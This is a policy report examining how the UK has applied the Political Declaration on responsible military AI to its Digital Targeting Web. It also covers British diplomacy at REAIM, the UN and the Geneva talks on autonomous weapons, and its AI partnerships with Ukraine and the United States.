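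The UK Government's 2024 answer to the Lords is still its fullest official account of human control. It described layers of control: policy, testing and training before an attack; targeting procedures, limits on the system and monitoring during it; and reports and investigations afterwards. As in the 2022 policy, the amount of autonomy would depend on the setting, with less in a crowded city than at sea. This is a reasonable general scheme, but the government wrote it more than a year before announcing the web, so it cannot show how the web's designers will apply it.

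Critics doubt that people can still exercise proper judgement when AI speeds up targeting. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* argues that a programme built for speed puts at risk the human judgement required by two rules of humanitarian law, distinction and precaution. The duty of precaution requires planners to do everything feasible to check that a target is military.

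Drone Wars UK argues that the technology is advancing faster than political and legal debate about whether armed forces should use it at all. Its article *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* points to a strike during the 2026 American and Israeli war on Iran that reportedly killed over 150 civilians, most of them children. The article quotes a Bloomberg investigation in which officials said work that had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts was finished in days, with more than a thousand potential targets to reassess and approve.

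Reports have blamed human error for Minab, and nothing in this evidence shows that software chose the school. Minab is therefore more a warning about hurried human review than proof of what AI does. The targeting web risks producing that kind of review. People who must approve hundreds of proposals quickly have little chance to catch a mistake, whether it came from a machine or an old database.

### Reports of strikes without human approval

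In early June 2026 several outlets repeated the claim that British officials might allow lethal strikes without human approval. Their reports trace back to the Financial Times article in which Carns described British missiles. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) credits the newspaper, and a blog post, *Lethal strikes without human approval* (2026), names the reporter as Charles Clover. The later reports made the claim more prominent without adding evidence for it.

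The article reports that some unnamed officials wanted human involvement in choosing and attacking targets to become optional, which would be a real change of policy. It also reports a different claim from Carns, who said there must always be a human in the loop but that forces also needed "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required". He insisted that this was consistent with existing policy. That could be true if he meant removing live supervision from a weapon whose limits people had already set, but not if he meant removing people from the decision entirely.

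Jessica Dorsey, a specialist in international law at Utrecht University, told the Financial Times that no specific UK commitment explicitly bans taking humans out of targeting decisions. But she warned that doing so could put significant pressure on the legal frameworks for responsibility, foreseeability and civilian protection. The Declaration sets no standard of its own on this point, so it would not stop the UK from making this change either.

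There is no known public decision to drop the requirement, but in February 2026 the government began a review of the regulations for uncrewed and autonomous systems, which it said needed updating for "the current era of threat". Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) records that by 1 September Wes Streeting had become the third defence secretary since the start of the summer and Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. An interview from May is therefore weak evidence of what the government intends now.

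### The AI Ethics Advisory Panel

The MoD set up its AI Ethics Advisory Panel in 2021 to give expert advice on its AI principles and policies, and to scrutinise and challenge them. Its members came from defence, universities, industry and civil society. They helped to write the 2022 principles and, at their sixth meeting in September 2023, considered a study of how three MoD research projects were applying them.

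The Lords committee thought the panel was not open enough. The government had called transparency and challenge central to its approach, but the committee had "not found this yet to be the case". It asked the MoD to publish the panel's membership, terms of reference, agendas and minutes, and to have the panel examine autonomous weapons and the use of the principles in armed conflict. The government admitted it had more to do, promised to publish the minutes, and said the panel's remit already covered those subjects. It was still considering whether outside experts could look at sensitive military uses.

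Even at its most active, the panel was a limited check. It could advise on a project but not block it, and it was chaired by the Second Permanent Secretary, who now approves projects with severe risks under JSP 936. The panel last met in December 2025, and its successor has reportedly yet to meet. If so, no such panel met in the year when the MoD presented the web's principles to industry, tried it in a major exercise and announced £1.8 billion for it.

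### The web under four of the Declaration's measures

The Digital Targeting Web is a good test of the Declaration because using it could have serious consequences. Measures C (senior oversight), G (training), I (testing) and J (safeguards such as deactivation) are especially relevant.

Ministers announced the programme, the Strategic Defence Review set its date and the Defence Investment Plan funds it, which is evidence of senior oversight of the programme as a whole. RUSI's recommendation that its leaders need more authority suggests that this oversight is not yet strong enough to align the different parts of defence. Nothing public contradicts measure C. Giving junior commanders power over individual strikes would not contradict it either on Steene and Jenks's reading, under which the measure does not cover use. The main unknown is who has accepted the risk. The web consists of many connected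 services, so project teams could rate the risk of each as moderate without anyone senior assessing the risk of the combination.

The government has accepted the principle of training, and soldiers have practised with the web in at least one exercise, but it is unknown whether anyone taught them to resist automation bias. Two of the slides are in tension with that aim, though they do not prove a breach. One referred to "human by exception", which would make agreement with the machine the normal outcome. Another had a goal of "XX targets in XX time", with the numbers left blank, which could reward people for approving quickly. Tollast and colleagues also found that practitioners often had no common understanding of how their roles would change, which makes it hard to train them. The most useful figure the MoD could release would be how often operators reject the software's proposals, including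 those that testers have deliberately made wrong.

The Army used the web outside a laboratory in Exercise Arrcade Strike, but this does not show that the web passed a safety test, because an exercise can demonstrate that messages travel quickly without measuring how many of the targets were real. A proper test would include military equipment close to civilians and false radio signals, which an enemy could use to draw fire or make the Army waste ammunition. It would also cover the whole connected system, because a sensor and a targeting program that each work well alone can fail together. RUSI recommends exercises at a realistic scale to test data sharing and battlefield results. The slide about tempo conflicts with the spirit of measure I, but no public evidence shows that anyone skipped a test. The results, error rates and conditions for approval are unknown.

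Least is known about deactivation. The government's general account of human control includes monitoring systems and setting their limits, but no public description has been found of how an operator would stop a faulty part of the web. Switching off one program might not be enough if it had already sent false targets to several weapons. The operator would also need to recall those targets, perhaps while an enemy was jamming communications. Carns's remark about taking people out of the loop does not contradict measure J, since a weapon can act without live supervision and still have a means of deactivation. It is not publicly known whether the web will have one, or whether it would work in time.

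## What the UK has reported and argued abroad since

Under the Declaration's second commitment, the UK promised to publicise its endorsement and report on implementation. British ministers and officials have said a lot about military AI since November 2023 but have rarely mentioned the Declaration.

### British references to the Declaration

In February 2024, three months after endorsing the Political Declaration, the UK Government responded to the Lords committee on AI in weapons. Its examples of its international work on responsible military AI included the first REAIM summit, NATO's AI strategy and the AI Partnership for Defense, a group of 16 like-minded countries, but not the Political Declaration. The response did discuss the Bletchley Declaration, the agreement from the AI Safety Summit, because the committee had asked about it. The government promised to consider applying the Bletchley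 principles more explicitly to defence.

In October 2024 the Foreign Office and the MoD published the UK's *Voluntary Report on the Implementation of International Humanitarian Law at Domestic Level*, which covers autonomous weapons for the first time. It lists declarations that the UK has endorsed but omits the Political Declaration. The omission proves little, because the report is expressly not exhaustive and officials may have considered the Declaration defence policy rather than law.

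The only clear British reference to the Declaration found for this report is from 2025, when the UN Secretary-General asked governments for their views on military AI. The United Kingdom replied that it "welcomes progress made through initiatives like the REAIM Summits" and the "US-led Political Declaration". It also described the 2022 principles, JSP 936 and its policy on human involvement, which is the kind of information the second commitment calls for. But the submission does not mention that the UK had endorsed the Declaration or link any British rule to any of the ten measures.

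Later statements returned to the earlier pattern. In June 2025 Luke Pollard, then armed forces minister, told MPs that the UK was discussing responsible AI "through the UN and other processes", according to Hansard's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). In October 2026 a Conservative MP asked the most direct question, which was how the UK was cooperating with other countries to regulate military AI. The Foreign Office cited the UN, REAIM and NATO in its answer, recorded in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026).

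The United Kingdom's *Status of the Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 1949*, a report to the UN from May 2026, covers REAIM and two other political declarations, one on explosive weapons in populated areas and one on protecting humanitarian workers, but not the Declaration on military AI. So the UK does report on political promises of this kind, though it had a recent development to report on explosive weapons, because the states behind that declaration had held a conference in November 2025.

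This does not show that the UK has abandoned the Declaration. The UK's silence began while the Biden administration was still promoting it, and the one favourable reference came after Biden had left office, so British references have not followed the level of American support. A more likely explanation is that officials saw the Declaration as an American project that added little to existing British policy. They may also think JSP 936 and the 2025 summary of assurance statements provide all the information the commitment requires. If so, they have met half of the commitment, but other endorsing states would have to work out which of the Declaration's measures the documents cover.

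### The endorsing states' own meetings

Endorsing states also promised to continue discussions. They met in the United States on 19 and 20 March 2024. The State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries, at least a few of which had not endorsed the Declaration. Akin Gump records that the endorsing states planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. The UK chaired none of them, and no public account of what it contributed has been found.

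The process then stopped when the US administration changed in January 2025, according to *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, a February 2026 Just Security article. No sign of a later meeting has been found. Every endorsing state committed to keep talking, and nothing in the declaration prevents the UK or Canada from calling a meeting. But the State Department had organised the process from the start, and reviving an American initiative without American support would be awkward for an ally.

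The Trump administration does not appear to have withdrawn from the Declaration. In its own 2025 submission to the Secretary-General, the United States summarised the ten measures with approval, put the number of endorsing states at 58 as of March 2025, and described the Declaration as a forum for governments to discuss practical steps. It also argued that a new regulatory process at the UN "would be inappropriate", and promised to resist restrictions that would hold back legitimate innovation. The United States thus used the Declaration partly as a reason for having no further rules, whereas Steene and Jenks had presented it as a first step.

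No later American statement about the Declaration has been found, and American policy has since moved further from the Declaration's aims. Just Security reports that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle, calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism", and accepts "any lawful use" of AI. Accepting any lawful use is compatible with measure B, on legal compliance, but harder to reconcile with the measures on bias, training and testing, which go beyond legal compliance. The Pentagon may still follow those measures under its older rules, which the 2025 submission praised as "the gold standard".

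### The REAIM summits

The UK has been much more visible in REAIM. It co-hosted the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, which produced a *Blueprint for Action* with 20 recommended actions on international security, implementation and future governance. Over 60 countries endorsed it. China refused, mainly because of wording on human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Declaration's negotiators had cut a similar passage the year before, so the UK could use REAIM to support the principle among a larger group of states.

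The third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, attracted much less support. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its declaration, according to RBC-Ukraine's *US and China refuse to sign declaration on military use of AI*. The UK signed, as did Canada, France, Germany and Ukraine. Delegates blamed some of the reluctance on tension between the United States and Europe, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The American and Chinese delegations were also much smaller than in Seoul, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

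In May 2026 the UK quoted to the UN a passage from the A Coruña text in which the signatories "invite all stakeholders, as applicable" to uphold international law throughout the life of a military AI system. The passage shows how little the text commits its signatories to. States already have to obey international law, and an invitation is weaker than the Declaration's promise that endorsing states "will" implement its measures.

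Just Security suggested before the summit that REAIM could fill the gap the Declaration left on operational questions. It could do so as a place to share testing and training methods. As a source of commitments, REAIM has the opposite problem to the Declaration, because it still meets but fewer states signed its latest text.

### Votes at the United Nations

After the Seoul summit, its co-hosts raised military AI at the UN General Assembly. On 24 December 2024, the Assembly adopted the resulting resolution, which asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, by 159 votes to 2 with 5 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, 2024). The UK co-sponsored the resolution and the United States supported it.

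In its reply to the Secretary-General, the UK was more open about risk than in most of its domestic statements. It warned that AI could "compress decision times dramatically", that people often cannot tell how a system reached its output, and that operators could trust that output too much. These are also the main worries about the Digital Targeting Web. For future talks, the UK proposed new communication channels between states, transparency mechanisms, confidence-building measures and "arms control agreements that reflect the impact of military AI". The last proposal is a little inconsistent with the UK's resistance to a treaty on autonomous weapons, though an agreement on military AI need not ban a weapon.

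The Secretary-General's report of June 2025 was followed that October by a second resolution, which called an informal meeting. This time the United States voted against, warning of a path towards "a global governance regime". Klare (2026) reports that the meeting took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 and that the United States did not attend. The UK government told Parliament in October 2026 that it was working with partners on the follow-up. The UK and the United States, which were united in London in 2023, therefore now disagree about whether the UN should deal with the subject at all.

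They were closer on a Mexican resolution of October 2025 about AI in nuclear command and control, which called on disarmament bodies to address the risks urgently. According to Just Security, no nuclear-armed state, including the UK, supported it. The British government had told the Lords in 2024 that it was encouraging other nuclear powers to promise human political control of their weapons. It apparently prefers to pursue this among the nuclear powers, where its own promise has some influence, but its explanation for the vote could not be found.

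### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

The UK prefers to discuss autonomous weapons in the expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In late 2023 it joined the consensus that gave the group a stronger mandate, to draft "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. In May 2025 the UK helped lead a joint statement in New York that called the convention the best chance of progress. Article 36, a British group that campaigns for limits on weapons, argues in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* that the statement's real purpose was to stop states from taking the issue elsewhere.

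The same article criticises the UK for not joining the 42 states that declared the draft elements ready for formal negotiation on 5 September 2025. France, Germany and more than a dozen other NATO members signed. Article 36 considered this a very small thing to ask of a government that had called the convention its preferred forum. The United Kingdom's *Working paper* (2025) of that November suggests the government's reasoning. It praised the draft as the group's best opportunity and said that the existing mandate, due to run until the end of 2026, allowed "good time" to finish. That is a reason for waiting a year, but it does not explain what the UK wanted to happen afterwards.

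The expert group finished its work on 4 September 2026 and adopted its report by consensus, its chair told a United Nations preparatory meeting. The convention's review conference in November then had to decide what to do next. Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and Ireland, proposed starting negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. Instead, the conference agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and left open whether the result would be binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

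Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The UK was not one of the seven proposers, but neither were most of the states that had called for negotiations in 2025, so its absence from that group is weak evidence of its position. How the UK argued during the conference is not known. The outcome shows the drawback of the forum the UK chose. The convention works by consensus, which keeps the major military powers involved but lets any one of them block an agreement.

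### Whether existing law is enough

The UK bases its case against a new treaty on humanitarian law, which the government described to the Lords as an "effective, proven and technology-agnostic framework". In its view, the law already forbids indiscriminate attacks whether a person or a machine picks the target, so banning a type of machine would only constrain states that obey the rules. In April 2024 the Earl of Minto, then a defence minister, repeated to the Lords the government's fear that states acting in bad faith would exploit a definition, Computer Weekly reported.

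The International Committee of the Red Cross, the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, disagrees. Before the November conference it called legally binding rules urgent, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). It has argued since 2021 that someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not choose the exact target or the exact time and place of the attack, yet the law depends on human judgements about those things. States also disagree about how much control the law requires. The Red Cross therefore wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and to restrict the rest, for example by limiting where and how long they operate. The Geneva draft would require "appropriate human judgement and control", but Article 36 points out that it contains no ban on weapons that target people.

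Minto's argument about bad faith seems weak, because a government that ignores a new treaty can ignore humanitarian law too. The UK also accepts that treaties on particular weapons are worth having. In the same November 2025 working paper, it promised to keep urging states to join the conventions banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, even though humanitarian law already governed both.

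The government's technical objection to a definition is stronger, not least because an inspector could not easily tell what limits a crew had set on a missile. But it is mainly an objection to a ban, and less so to the Red Cross's restrictions on use, which resemble the context-appropriate human involvement the UK says it already has. If the UK follows its own policy, a binding rule of that kind should constrain it fairly little, unless it wants to keep the option of changing the policy.

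Cole and Wilkinson cite reports that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, apparently the first such deaths documented in Ukraine. Supporters of a treaty can say this is the harm they warned about. The UK could reply that Russia would probably not have kept to a treaty.

### Partnerships with Ukraine and the United States

While these talks went on, the UK made two agreements to develop military AI faster. On 24 August 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham and the Ukrainian president signed an AI partnership that gives the UK access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train its systems on battlefield data.

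The preamble of the UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* refers to the "safe, responsible, and operationally decisive application of Defence AI". The two governments plan "joint assurance", research on AI assurance and "proportionate governance". The text does not define any of these terms or mention humanitarian law, the protection of civilians, human control or the Political Declaration. It is short and non-binding, and more detailed terms may follow, as further arrangements are due within months.

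British rules still apply to the partnership, including JSP 936's check on foreign AI and its testing requirements. Battlefield data could make the tests far more realistic, but a model trained on data from the front line in Ukraine may perform badly at sea or in a city full of civilians. "Joint assurance" will be useful if it includes checking for this problem.

Burnham announced a partnership on AI and autonomy with the United States on 22 September. Cole and Wilkinson describe its aims as greater interoperability between the two armed forces, the use of AI for defence and the protection of critical infrastructure. They mention no terms on responsible use, but their summary is brief and may have left them out. The Declaration would be an obvious text for such terms to cite, since both governments endorsed it. The terms would matter more here than in 2023, because British forces would be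 connecting their systems to those of a partner whose stated limit on using AI is now that the use be lawful.

On 30 November Burnham called for humans to keep control of AI. No evidence has been found that he meant to include military use, so his statement cannot be counted as a new promise about weapons.
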